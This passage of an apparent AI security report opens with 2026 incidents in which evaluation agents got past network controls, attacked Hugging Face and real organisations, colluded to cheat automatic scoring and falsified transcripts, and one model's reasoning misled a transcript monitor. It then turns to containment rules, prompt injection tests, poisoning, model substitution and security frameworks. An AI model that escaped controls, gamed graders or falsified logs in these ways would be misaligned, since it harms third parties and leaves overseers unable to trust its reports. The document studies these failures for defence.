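In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Agents based on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and began to contain it the next day. In its August report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation.

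Staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents' activity seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it.

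Broken test tasks contributed to this. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and some of these may have been impossible, yet they made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An agent that cannot complete its task in the intended way may keep looking for another way, and these agents had far more time to look than OpenAI's customers give their agents.

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, although only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two reports may refer to different logs, but either way, evaluators should keep a record that the tested model cannot alter. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, so their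 counts are estimates.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one of the main findings of OpenAI's report was that earlier signs had not led anyone to stop the tests. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the responders decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring, which was adjusted after the breach, would have alerted its security team more than a day before it happened, though this judgement is made with hindsight.

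OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of these runs had led to unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. An outside evaluator, Irregular, had built the test environment, and a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out of it. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, and neither company knew that this was wrong. The two organisations that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

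Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. An evaluator who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. Even Anthropic's large search missed a set of transcripts, and the company later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

The companies' first explanations may also be wrong. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, because the models had written that they believed the systems were simulated. It withdrew that strong claim in a later assessment. When Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that biased reasoning and recklessness were part of the cause, but also that proper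 isolation would have prevented the incidents.

All these tests used models without the safeguards that protect the public versions, because the developers wanted to measure the models' full abilities. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the software and instructions that customers normally get reduced the tendency to attack outside systems more than 100-fold. Testing the models without these additions therefore overstated the danger from the released product, but the company was running them that way internally, and they caused real damage. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that caused most of it, so a security review limited to products would have left that model out.

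### What containment an evaluator must now show

These incidents changed what developers require of anyone who tests such models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the following:

1. The test runs in a hardened, isolated environment. By default, its only outside connection is to the model itself, and the evaluator checks this before every evaluation.
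2. The model first tries to escape from the environment under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second isolated environment.
3. Someone confirms that each task has a solution.
4. The instructions state which systems and actions are in scope. They tell the model not to use the internet instead of asserting that it has no access, since the assertion may be false.
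5. A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and ends the run if the model goes out of scope.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made similar changes after agents in one of its tests acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) lists tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how AISI designs its tests. AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers have it. A sealed environment is safer but less realistic. Anthropic's rules allow exceptions if the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its scope.

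An evaluator should be able to prove that a test environment is isolated using independent measures. OpenAI now places separate layers of network control around each test environment and the wider computing cluster. Monitoring alone is weaker evidence of isolation. When Anthropic ran its new monitors on the old incidents, the live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but one kind that reviews transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. A firewall doesn't process the model's reasoning, so it can't fail in this way.

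Evaluators also need to record which configuration each run used. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same fault in one test scenario. The article argues that a customer should be able to find out months later whether its own tests used a faulty configuration. The record would also show which model version the evaluator tested, which the buyer needs to know anyway.

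The same precautions apply on a small scale to the company's mail assistant. If the copied mailbox can still send messages, a successful test injection could make the assistant email the real payroll file to a stranger. Before the first attack, the company should try to send a harmless message from the copied mailbox to an outside address and confirm that it never arrives.

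## Operation, updates and retirement

A test result applies to a system as it was on the day of the test, and it can become outdated even if nobody changes the system. The inputs a model receives change over time (drift), so old test data stops resembling them. Owners also retrain their models, suppliers replace theirs, and attackers acquire new tools.

### Malware detectors tested in the wrong order

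Researchers often tested malware detectors by shuffling apps from several years, training on one part and testing on the rest. A detector tested this way can learn from malware that appeared after the apps it is tested on, which is impossible in real use. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious.

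They reported F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) with recall *R* (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

On shuffled data, a linear support vector machine scored 0.91 and a random forest scored 0.83. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, they scored 0.58 and 0.32, respectively.

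Too much malware in the test set can hide this decay. When 90% of the training and test apps were malicious, the two detectors had F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.96, even with training apps older than the test apps. But a detector that flagged every app would have a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1 on such a test set, giving an F1 of 0.95. If a realistic 10% of the test apps were malicious, its F1 would be only 0.18.

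Newer detectors also perform worse over time. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained several on apps from 2013 and tested them on apps from later years. The table gives average F1 scores for detectors that analyze an app's code and permissions without running the app.

| Detector | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
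| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Deep network (transformer) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The scores varied so much from year to year that small differences between the rows mean little. In the last period, the boosted trees still ranked a random malicious app above a random harmless one about 84% of the time. Part of the performance loss may therefore come from an outdated threshold, which an owner can adjust without retraining the model.

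Retraining helps only partly. Kamol and colleagues tried two methods, and with 400 newly labelled apps a month, the better one scored 0.87 for 2016–2017 and 0.71 for 2018–2025. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the earlier study, also found that detectors may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining.

*Moirae* (2026) reports that a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92.46% accuracy on 2017 apps to 61.50% on 2021 apps, while the study's own system of LLM agents stayed between about 87% and 92% without retraining. The comparison may overstate the agents' advantage, because their LLM probably learned from text written after 2021 and so may have had the same information from the future that inflated the older results.

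Attackers cause some of the drift. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners and edit them until no scanner flags them.

The company can use its past mail to estimate how long a test result for its spam filter will stay valid. It trains a filter on mail up to December and tests it on each later month separately, with and without simulated attacks. Suppose the filter catches 96% of spam in January, 94% in February, 91% in March and 86% in April. If the company needs at least 90%, the result stayed valid for three months. The next result could become outdated sooner if a new spam campaign begins.

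### Retraining can undo hardening

An update that improves accuracy can also make a model easier to attack. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos et al., 2026) compared five ways of maintaining Android malware detectors over three years. Some detectors received adversarial training at the start, and some learned each month from 400 newly labelled apps. The attacker had full access to the detector at the start.

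| Maintenance | F1 over three years | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 99.9% |
| Monthly retraining | 0.50 | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training at the start | 0.30 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training at the start, then monthly retraining | 0.48 | 19.4% |
| Adversarial training at the start, then monthly retraining that includes attack samples | 0.49 | 0.6% |

The ordinary monthly updates to the hardened detectors looked beneficial when judged by F1 alone, but they raised the attack success rate from 0.1% to 19.4%. Including attack samples in the updates prevented most of this increase. However, the attacker's strategy was fixed from the start, so an attacker who adapted to each update might have done better.

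A hardened detector can also become vulnerable without changing if attackers gain more material to work with. McFadden and colleagues hardened malware detectors against an attacker who hid malware by adding pieces of harmless code. The attacker succeeded 8.7% of the time with half of the available pieces, as assumed in the hardening, and 91.3% of the time with all of them.

Few studies test drift and deliberate attacks together. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) claims to be the first to do so for detectors that use domain adaptation, which adjusts a model to data unlike its original training data.

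Some owners retrain at fixed intervals, while others try to retrain less often by waiting until a statistical test detects drift. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares the two approaches. A drift test measures changes across many inputs, so it would probably miss a handful of carefully written phishing emails. With either approach, the company should repeat the security tests after every retraining. For the spam filter, a script can redraw the security evaluation curve in minutes.

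### Six months of changes to the mail assistant

The mail assistant can change even if the company doesn't change its own code. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that retrieved documents and memory keep changing after deployment. Batzolis and colleagues treat updates as a separate life-cycle stage because updates spread automatically, often without review.

Suppose the company tests the assistant fully in December and the following changes happen over the next six months.

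| Month | Change | Retest | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Staff shorten the assistant's standing instructions | Partial | Reruns its saved attacks, since the new wording may have weakened a rule |
| February | The assistant starts searching a folder of contracts that suppliers can edit | Partial | Hides injections in contracts and checks who can see which files |
| March | The assistant starts keeping notes between conversations | Partial | Plants an instruction in one conversation and looks for its effects in later ones |
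| April | Forty more employees get the assistant, with the same permissions | None | Recalculates the overall risk |
| May | The assistant can pay invoices | Full | Rewrites its list of failures and tests every route to a payment |
| June | The supplier switches to a new model under the same name | Full | Repeats every test, since the old results describe another model |

When a system starts reading a new source of text, evaluators need to test attacks through that source. Giving the system the power to take new actions makes every successful prompt injection more harmful, and a new model can respond differently to any attack.

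The April change doesn't affect the success rate per attempt, but it gives attackers more targets. If an injection has an independent 0.1% chance of success in each mailbox, going from 60 to 100 mailboxes raises an attacker's chance of at least one success from about 5.8% to 9.5%.

Changes can also combine. An instruction hidden in a contract in February could enter the assistant's notes in March and trigger a payment in May. Each test might pass because none covers the whole chain, so the May retest has to cover it.

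The company still needs to do some testing in a month without changes, because somebody may publish a new attack. It could run its saved attacks automatically every week and add new public ones. A sudden rise in successful attacks would call for a full retest, but a steady result would show only that these attacks still fail. The company should also be able to return to an earlier configuration, since Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the lack of rollback among typical weaknesses of the maintenance stage.

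### Which model is answering

The company may not notice the June change if the supplier doesn't announce it. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines "service integrity" to mean that the service's answers follow nearly the same probability distribution as the agreed model's, and that the price matches the number of tokens used. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a supplier that sells access to a model with 70 billion parameters but answers with one that has 8 billion.

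Zhou and colleagues cite a mid-2024 audit of nine suppliers of Llama models, whose weights are public. At 11 of 31 access points, the answers followed a different distribution from those of the original weights. Quantisation or different software settings could have the same effect, so this does not prove that the suppliers were dishonest. But the results of a security test on the original weights might not apply to those services.

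In this kind of audit, the tester sends the same prompts to the service and to her own copy of the model, then measures how similar the answers are. Suppose two answers from the service have an average similarity of 0.8, as do two answers from her copy, but an answer from each has a similarity of only 0.6. The measured difference is

0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.4

If both sets came from the same model, the difference would be close to zero. She can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times to see how often chance produces a difference as large as 0.4. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the distortions tried, so it can miss substitutions.

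Customers of a closed model have no copy of it to use for comparison. They can save its answers and compare them with later ones, which may reveal a change but cannot show that the earlier model was the one advertised.

| What the customer wants to know | Model with public weights | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the advertised model? | She can compare it with her own copy | She depends on the supplier's evidence |
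| Has the model changed? | She can compare it with her own copy or with earlier answers | She can compare it with earlier answers |
| Is the bill for hidden reasoning tokens correct? | She cannot check alone | She cannot check alone |

A dishonest supplier could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the advertised model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that checks based only on a model's answers or style are often weak against realistic substitution. It proposes that a trusted auditor hold secret verification material and check the user-visible summaries of the model's reasoning. The company should at least mix its test prompts with ordinary traffic. The prompts should include saved attacks, because an update could weaken refusals while leaving everyday replies almost unchanged.

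Stronger proofs of a model's identity need the supplier's help, because customers cannot turn them on themselves. Zhou and colleagues describe a cryptographic method that proves a model with up to 13 billion parameters produced an answer, but each proof takes up to 15 minutes. Special hardware can instead certify what is running, and on one family of Nvidia chips its protected mode slows most LLM queries by less than 7%. Even a perfect proof would show only that the model is the agreed one, and that model may still follow injected instructions.

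A customer can test some other properties of the service without the supplier's help. Suppliers often save work by caching the beginnings of prompts, so a repeated prompt gets a faster answer. If customers share the cache, one customer can use response times to check guesses about another's prompts. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit from late 2024 that found caching at 8 of 17 suppliers, 7 of which shared the cache between customers. A customer can check for a shared cache by sending a long, unusual prompt from one account and then from another, and comparing the response times over many trials.

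### Feedback from users as training data

An attack during operation can also affect the next version of a model. Batzolis and colleagues warn that developers may add hostile feedback from a deployed application to their training data. For example, a spammer with several hijacked accounts could report her own messages as "not spam". If the company retrains its filter on user reports every month, the next version will learn to let similar messages through, even though she never had access to the training system.

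The way a company selects training examples can increase a spammer's influence. McFadden and colleagues' monthly updates used the 400 apps that the detector was most uncertain about. If the company selected 400 emails in the same way, a spammer could send 100 messages written to score close to the threshold. She might then supply a quarter of the new examples, even if the company receives a million emails a month. She could not choose their labels if trained staff assigned them, but she could use hijacked accounts to do so if the labels came from user reports.

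User reports can also corrupt the test. If the company evaluates the new filter on the same reports, the poisoned version will look more accurate because its predictions match the false labels. The company therefore needs a separate test set labelled by its own staff. Each month it can train one filter with the new reports and one without them, and compare the two on that set. It can also limit how many reports each account contributes.

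Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that poisoned human feedback can plant triggers in LLMs. The company can ask its supplier whether employees' ratings of the assistant's replies enter the training data, but it cannot check the answer from outside.

### Monitoring deployed systems

Monitoring covers real use, which tests can only imitate. In March 2026 NIST published AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, and divides monitoring into six categories.

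| Category | Main question | Example of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Monitors often lack correct answers to compare with the system's outputs |
| Operational | Does the service stay consistent? | Logs lie scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Users ignore requests for feedback |
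| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | A system may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and other rules? | The rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Incident reports can miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

Other obstacles affect every category. Organisations lack trusted standards for monitoring, and they often cannot see inside the models they use. Systems change quickly, and companies have little incentive to share information about incidents. Monitoring also costs money and needs experts who are hard to hire.

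Deceptive behaviour is the only obstacle that Rao and colleagues list specifically for security, but the general obstacles they discuss include the reporting of incidents and vulnerabilities, which also affects security monitoring. Their publication collects the views of workshop participants and researchers and does not measure how common or serious each obstacle is. NIST's announcement (2026) lists as open questions how often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing.

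Rao and colleagues also warn that monitoring may threaten security and privacy. To detect when the mail assistant has followed an injected instruction, the company may have to log what the assistant reads, which creates a second store of private mail. A month without alerts may mean that there were no attacks or that the monitor missed them. To test the monitor, the company can plant a few harmless injections each week and count how many it catches.

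### What remains after retirement

Batzolis and colleagues compare their life cycle with twelve earlier frameworks and studies, only two of which cover every stage from the first to decommissioning. Yet a model's weights, logs and access keys remain in place after the model is turned off, until somebody removes them.

A retired model's weights can still reveal training data. Someone who obtains them can query the model without limit and use attacks that nobody knew about when it was in service. An old detector may also help an attacker evade its replacement. McFadden and colleagues trained an attack on detectors from one period and used it against detectors of the same design trained in another. Within twenty queries, the attack evaded them 96.6% of the time, as often as when the periods matched. The company should therefore protect a retired spam filter as carefully as the current one, or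 delete it.

After the company shuts the assistant down, a forgotten access key may still open the mailbox or let a stranger use the LLM service at the company's expense. The company should revoke every key and then try each one to confirm that it no longer works.

Software often uses the publisher's account name and the model's name to download a public model. If the publisher deletes the account and somebody else registers the same name, the software may download the new owner's file instead. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, demonstrated this attack with abandoned names on Hugging Face. Publishers can prevent it by keeping their old accounts, and users can protect themselves by storing their own copy of the model or checking the file's hash before loading it.

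Nobody can prove that no copy of a file exists anywhere, but an assessor can collect narrower evidence.

| What the company retires | Available evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, logs and backups | A list of all known copies, deletion records and a failed attempt to restore them | Copies that nobody listed |
| Encrypted copies | Proof that the company destroyed the decryption key | Earlier copies of the key or of the decrypted file |
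| Access keys | The service refuses every old key | Keys that nobody recorded |
| Public model name | The publisher still controls the account | What happens if the publisher later gives it up |

### Removing a record from a trained model

If an employee asks the company to delete an email, removing the email from the archive does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it. Machine unlearning is meant to turn the model into one that could have resulted from training without the email.

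The most reliable method is to retrain without the record, which is easy for the spam filter. An auditor with the remaining emails can then repeat the training and compare the weights. For a larger model, the developer can divide the data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. To delete a record, the developer then retrains only the model that used it. But the developer has to plan this before training, and the combined system may be less accurate than a single model trained on all the data.

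For a large LLM, developers usually resort to approximate unlearning, which means training the model further so that it is less likely to produce the unwanted material. This may hide the material without removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods that also try to preserve the model's general abilities. At full precision, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have forgotten, but this rose to 83% after 4-bit quantisation, so testing only the full-precision model would have missed most of the remaining knowledge.

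Testing the finished model can show that unlearning failed, but it cannot prove that unlearning worked. Suppose the company had planted invented account numbers in its fine-tuning data and could extract them from the model before the supplier claimed to have deleted the data. If it can still extract one afterward, the unlearning has failed. If it can't, a better attack might still find them. Had the company been unable to extract any before the deletion, finding none afterward would be almost no evidence that the unlearning worked.

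The company can avoid much of this problem by keeping private mail out of the training data and letting the assistant search the mail when needed. It can then delete an email by removing it from the search index, along with any copies in the assistant's notes, the monitoring logs and the backups.

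## How standards and laws use model type and life cycle

Companies often follow a standard, a published list of attacks or a law when they decide what to test and which records to keep. Some of these documents organise their material by model type, some by life cycle stage, and others by the attacker's steps, the source of the risk or the system's purpose.

### Frameworks that start with the type of model

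In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues cover predictive AI and generative AI in separate chapters. The company would use the first for its spam filter and phishing detector, and the second for its mail assistant. The summary lists AI type first, life-cycle stage second and the attacker's goal third, but the main diagram in each chapter sorts attacks by goal, and the text adds the stage afterwards.

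The taxonomy's index gives some idea of how much the type of model matters. Counted by name, it has 13 attacks on predictive systems and 13 on generative ones, but only five appear in both lists: data poisoning, backdoor poisoning, targeted poisoning, model poisoning and membership inference. Four of the five corrupt the data or the model. The lists differ more for attacks on a model in use, with evasion only in the predictive list and prompt injection only in the generative one.

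This count is rough. The index lists model extraction only for predictive models, but the text also applies it to generative ones. The March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues is still current, but in June 2025 NIST reported an error on the page where the index begins. Two attacks with the same name may also need very different tests. For instance, an assessor can read a useful sample of the spam filter's training emails, but not of an LLM's training data.

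OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, also separates types of model, with one list for LLM applications and another for machine learning in general. The 2025 edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* starts with prompt injection but also includes supply-chain weaknesses and data and model poisoning. A company that chose this list because it uses an LLM would still have to look at several stages of the life cycle.

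### Frameworks that start with the life cycle

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, applies the same requirements to every type of model. It divides 13 principles among five phases of the life cycle.

| Phase | Principles | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | Give the system only the permissions it needs |
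| Development | 5 | Publish hashes of model components that others will use |
| Deployment | 1 | Tell users about limitations and possible failures |
| Maintenance | 2 | Log what the system and its users do |
| End of life | 1 | Securely delete data and configuration details |

ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires developers to test every model they release, and organisations to test a system before they deploy it. It only recommends that developers repeat the security tests after a major update, and that both groups use independent testers. If the mail assistant's supplier switches to a new model under the same name, the company would therefore want the supplier to treat the switch as a new release, which must be tested.

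ETSI links two life cycle stages by requiring developers to record where they got public data, because it accepts that they will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all. It recommends noting the web address and the time of collection. If somebody later reports that an attacker controlled a page for a week in March, the developer can check whether it collected the page that week.

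ETSI members had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard nationally. Estonia's catalogue entry for the standard lists no EU directive or regulation, so following it does not necessarily prove compliance with EU law.

A life-cycle framework can use the same controls at several stages. RAND's has four stages (design, development, deployment and operation), and 11 of its 15 families of controls appear in all four, including access control, supply-chain security and red-teaming. The stage mainly affects how a company applies them. For example, access control might limit who can change the training code during development, and which mailboxes an AI assistant can read during operation.

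### Frameworks that start with neither

ATLAS, a public collection of attack techniques run by the US non-profit MITRE, sorts techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at one step of an attack, such as gaining access or getting data out. This suits a security team trying to predict an intruder's next move. Batzolis and colleagues find it less suitable for assigning duties across the life cycle, and they list it among the frameworks that do not cover the whole cycle.

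China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards (TC260) published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* in September 2026. The framework first classifies risks by their source. Inherent risks come from weaknesses in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Application risks arise when people use or misuse AI, and derivative risks are wider effects on society, including the loss of human control.

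These groups mix model types and life-cycle stages. TC260's entry on data poisoning covers changes to training data and, after deployment, to a knowledge base, a web page or an agent's memory. Its entry on injection attacks covers altered inputs, malicious instructions and direct tampering with the weights. A later chapter does separate the stages, with guidance for development, deployment, operation and use. To grade a risk, TC260 considers where and how widely people use the system and how intelligent it is.

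Suppose an email contains a hidden instruction that makes the company's assistant send the payroll file to a stranger. The table shows where the company would look for help in each framework.

| Framework | First division | Where the attack fits |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy | Predictive or generative AI | Generative AI, then privacy, then indirect prompt injection |
| OWASP's LLM list | One type of application | Prompt injection |
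| ETSI EN 304 223 | Phase of the life cycle | Permissions under design, input checks under development, logs under maintenance |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's tactic | Several steps, ending with getting the file out |
| TC260's framework | Source of the risk | Injection attacks on models, and also hijacked goals in agents |

NIST or OWASP would help the tester most directly, because both have an entry for this attack. ETSI would be more useful to the manager who has to decide which team fixes what.

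### What the EU AI Act requires

Most duties under the EU AI Act depend first on a system's purpose. A system that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether it runs on logistic regression or an LLM. The company's three mail systems are probably not high-risk, but the assistant could become high-risk if the company began using it to rank applicants' emails.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. They must withstand attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The article sets no minimum robust accuracy or maximum attack success rate, so providers have to decide what level is appropriate.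 A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

Whether Article 55 applies depends on the model itself. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their providers must evaluate the model and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the equipment it runs on. A spam filter would fall far below that threshold, but the LLM behind the mail assistant might exceed it. The supplier would then have these duties, and the company could ask it for the evaluation and test results.

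Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

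The standard meant to turn Article 15's cybersecurity rules into detailed requirements, *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), is still a draft. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies that work together, opened it for comments and a vote by their members in May 2026 and planned to publish the standard on 12 January 2027. A provider that follows a standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirements only once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal, which had not happened for this draft.

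CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, under an exceptional procedure to speed up AI standards, members can skip the final vote if the first one is positive, but comments then have to wait for the next version. If members use this procedure for prEN 18282, the first edition could keep weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out.

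The draft sorts its measures by the same five kinds of threat as Article 15. For each kind, CEN-CENELEC gives ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. Sorting by threat partly follows the life cycle, since poisoning happens before or during training and evasion happens during use. A separate clause specifies points in the life cycle that call for new tests, and another short one covers generative models. According to the draft, some techniques may not be available for every type of system, and providers may use alternatives if they justify them in writing.

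### How Batzolis and colleagues derived 32 stages

None of these frameworks explains in much detail where one stage should end and the next begin. Batzolis and colleagues use a security criterion, starting a new stage when an important change occurs in who could attack (the actor), what the attacker could reach (the artefact) or how (the access).

They distinguish four kinds of actor: external adversaries, who have no legitimate access; insiders, such as data labellers, who do; supply-chain intermediaries, who handle models or software between developer and user; and end users, who have valid accounts but may misuse them. The table gives three examples of how the criterion separates neighbouring stages.

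| Neighbouring stages | What changes |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers, and alignment through ratings | The actor and the artefact, from people who prepare example answers to people who rank the model's answers |
| Setting up the model's server, and answering requests | The artefact, from configuration files to prompts and replies |
| Distributing a model for the first time, and updating it | The access, since updates arrive automatically and often without review |

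For LLM systems, this gives 32 stages: 6 for data, 9 for the model, 5 for distribution and 12 for the application. Batzolis and colleagues say 13 of them had not been separate stages before, including model signing, red-teaming and decommissioning, although developers already did several of these. They add 12 operational functions and 9 categories of governance, for a total of 53 units. They suggest that companies start with just the four layers and the three points where responsibility passes from one to the next, because few could manage so many units at once.

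Batzolis and colleagues describe the criterion as a guide, not a formal procedure, so another team could apply it carefully and get a different number of stages. They also note that some stages, such as alignment and agent coordination, are specific to LLMs, so the result depends on the type of model too. The company's spam filter has no alignment stage, no stored documents to search and no tools to control. An assessor therefore has to know roughly what type of system she is assessing before she can use this life cycle.

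### Decisions early, evidence late

Batzolis and colleagues then matched the stages with provisions from the EU AI Act, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in organisations. They left out provisions that apply to the whole life cycle and sorted the remaining 33 into two groups. Decision-shaping provisions govern choices, such as which data to collect. Evidence-producing provisions require records or procedures, such as logs and incident reports.

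| Part of the life cycle | Shape decisions | Produce evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and model | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| From the handover between model and distribution onwards | 0 | 22 | 22 |

From this pattern, Batzolis and colleagues conclude that an organisation could meet every later requirement even though nobody had verified its early decisions. For example, the supplier of the company's LLM could keep perfect logs and report every incident without having checked whether its raters were honest. The company would receive the logs but could not examine the ratings. Batzolis and colleagues describe a similar gap when responsibility passes from the provider to the deployer, who usually cannot see how the provider made its earlier choices.

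The exact count of 33 is uncertain. Their published table, which they call a representative excerpt, contains 32 provisions if a range such as "Arts. 16–17" counts as one, and 35 if each item in a range counts separately. It contains 33 only if the items are counted separately in the early layers and each range is counted as one in the later layers.

The classification is also open to dispute. Batzolis and colleagues describe the Act's duties for general-purpose models as evidence-producing, but their table puts two of these duties, the summary of training data and adversarial testing, in the data and model layers, so those layers contain at least two exceptions instead of one. They also count human oversight as evidence-producing, although Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The excerpt omits Article 15, the Act's main cybersecurity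 rule for high-risk systems, which covers poisoned data and attacks during use.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets binding rules for the training data of high-risk systems. A provider that breaks them can face the same fines as for later failures, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Batzolis and colleagues say that enforcement is absent from the data and model layers, where they think the most important decisions are made. That is too strong as a statement about the law, but more convincing as a description of practice, because regulators usually see a provider's records only after it has made these decisions.

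Reclassifying a few provisions would weaken the pattern but not reverse it. Batzolis and colleagues call the mapping interpretive and accept that other analysts might assign some provisions to neighbouring stages. They also match three kinds of attack to their stages, including malicious model files on Hugging Face in 2024, but as illustrations, not empirical validation. They plan a separate study to test the stages against known threats.

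The pattern may also be specific to the three chosen sources. In the ETSI standard, 9 of the 13 principles belong to design and development, and several of these require evidence, such as a record of where public training data came from.

### Why agreement among frameworks proves little

Several of these frameworks cover the whole life cycle, but this does not show that the stage of an attack affects security more than the type of model does. Different people work on a system at different stages, so dividing the work by stage helps managers assign it, even if nearly all successful attacks happen at one stage. For example, 1 of ETSI's 13 principles covers deployment, but that proportion does not measure deployment's share of the risk.

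The frameworks also draw on one another. The ETSI standard builds on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies and on a British government code of practice, as techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* notes. ETSI also refers readers to OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy. RAND uses threats from OWASP to rank its controls, and the scope of prEN 18282 repeats much of Article 15's wording. If five frameworks copy a list of stages from a sixth, their agreement adds little evidence for that list.

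Experts who support a life-cycle approach may still think the type of model matters. In *AI Security Assurance*, Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025) propose checking security throughout the life cycle, but report that methods of exploiting AI systems differ by algorithm, even though the threats are broadly similar. They have not yet tested their framework on real systems. In Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025), Vassilev says all models are vulnerable at all stages. This is a good reason for standards to cover every type and stage, but it does not help a company with one week for testing decide where to begin.

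To find out where most harm arises, researchers would need records of real attacks that give both the type of model and the stage at which the attacker got in. They would also need to know how many systems of each type were in use and how closely anyone monitored each stage. Suppose a company records 40 attacks on its mail assistant during operation and none during training. If it monitors the assistant every day but has never examined the training data, it can conclude very little from those numbers about which stage is more dangerous.

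## Why the life cycle is said to weigh more than the model type

Much AI security advice is organized by life cycle phase. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), for example, matches safeguards to each phase. Some writers go further and hold that the life cycle matters more than the type of model. This claim can mean at least three things, and the evidence differs for each.

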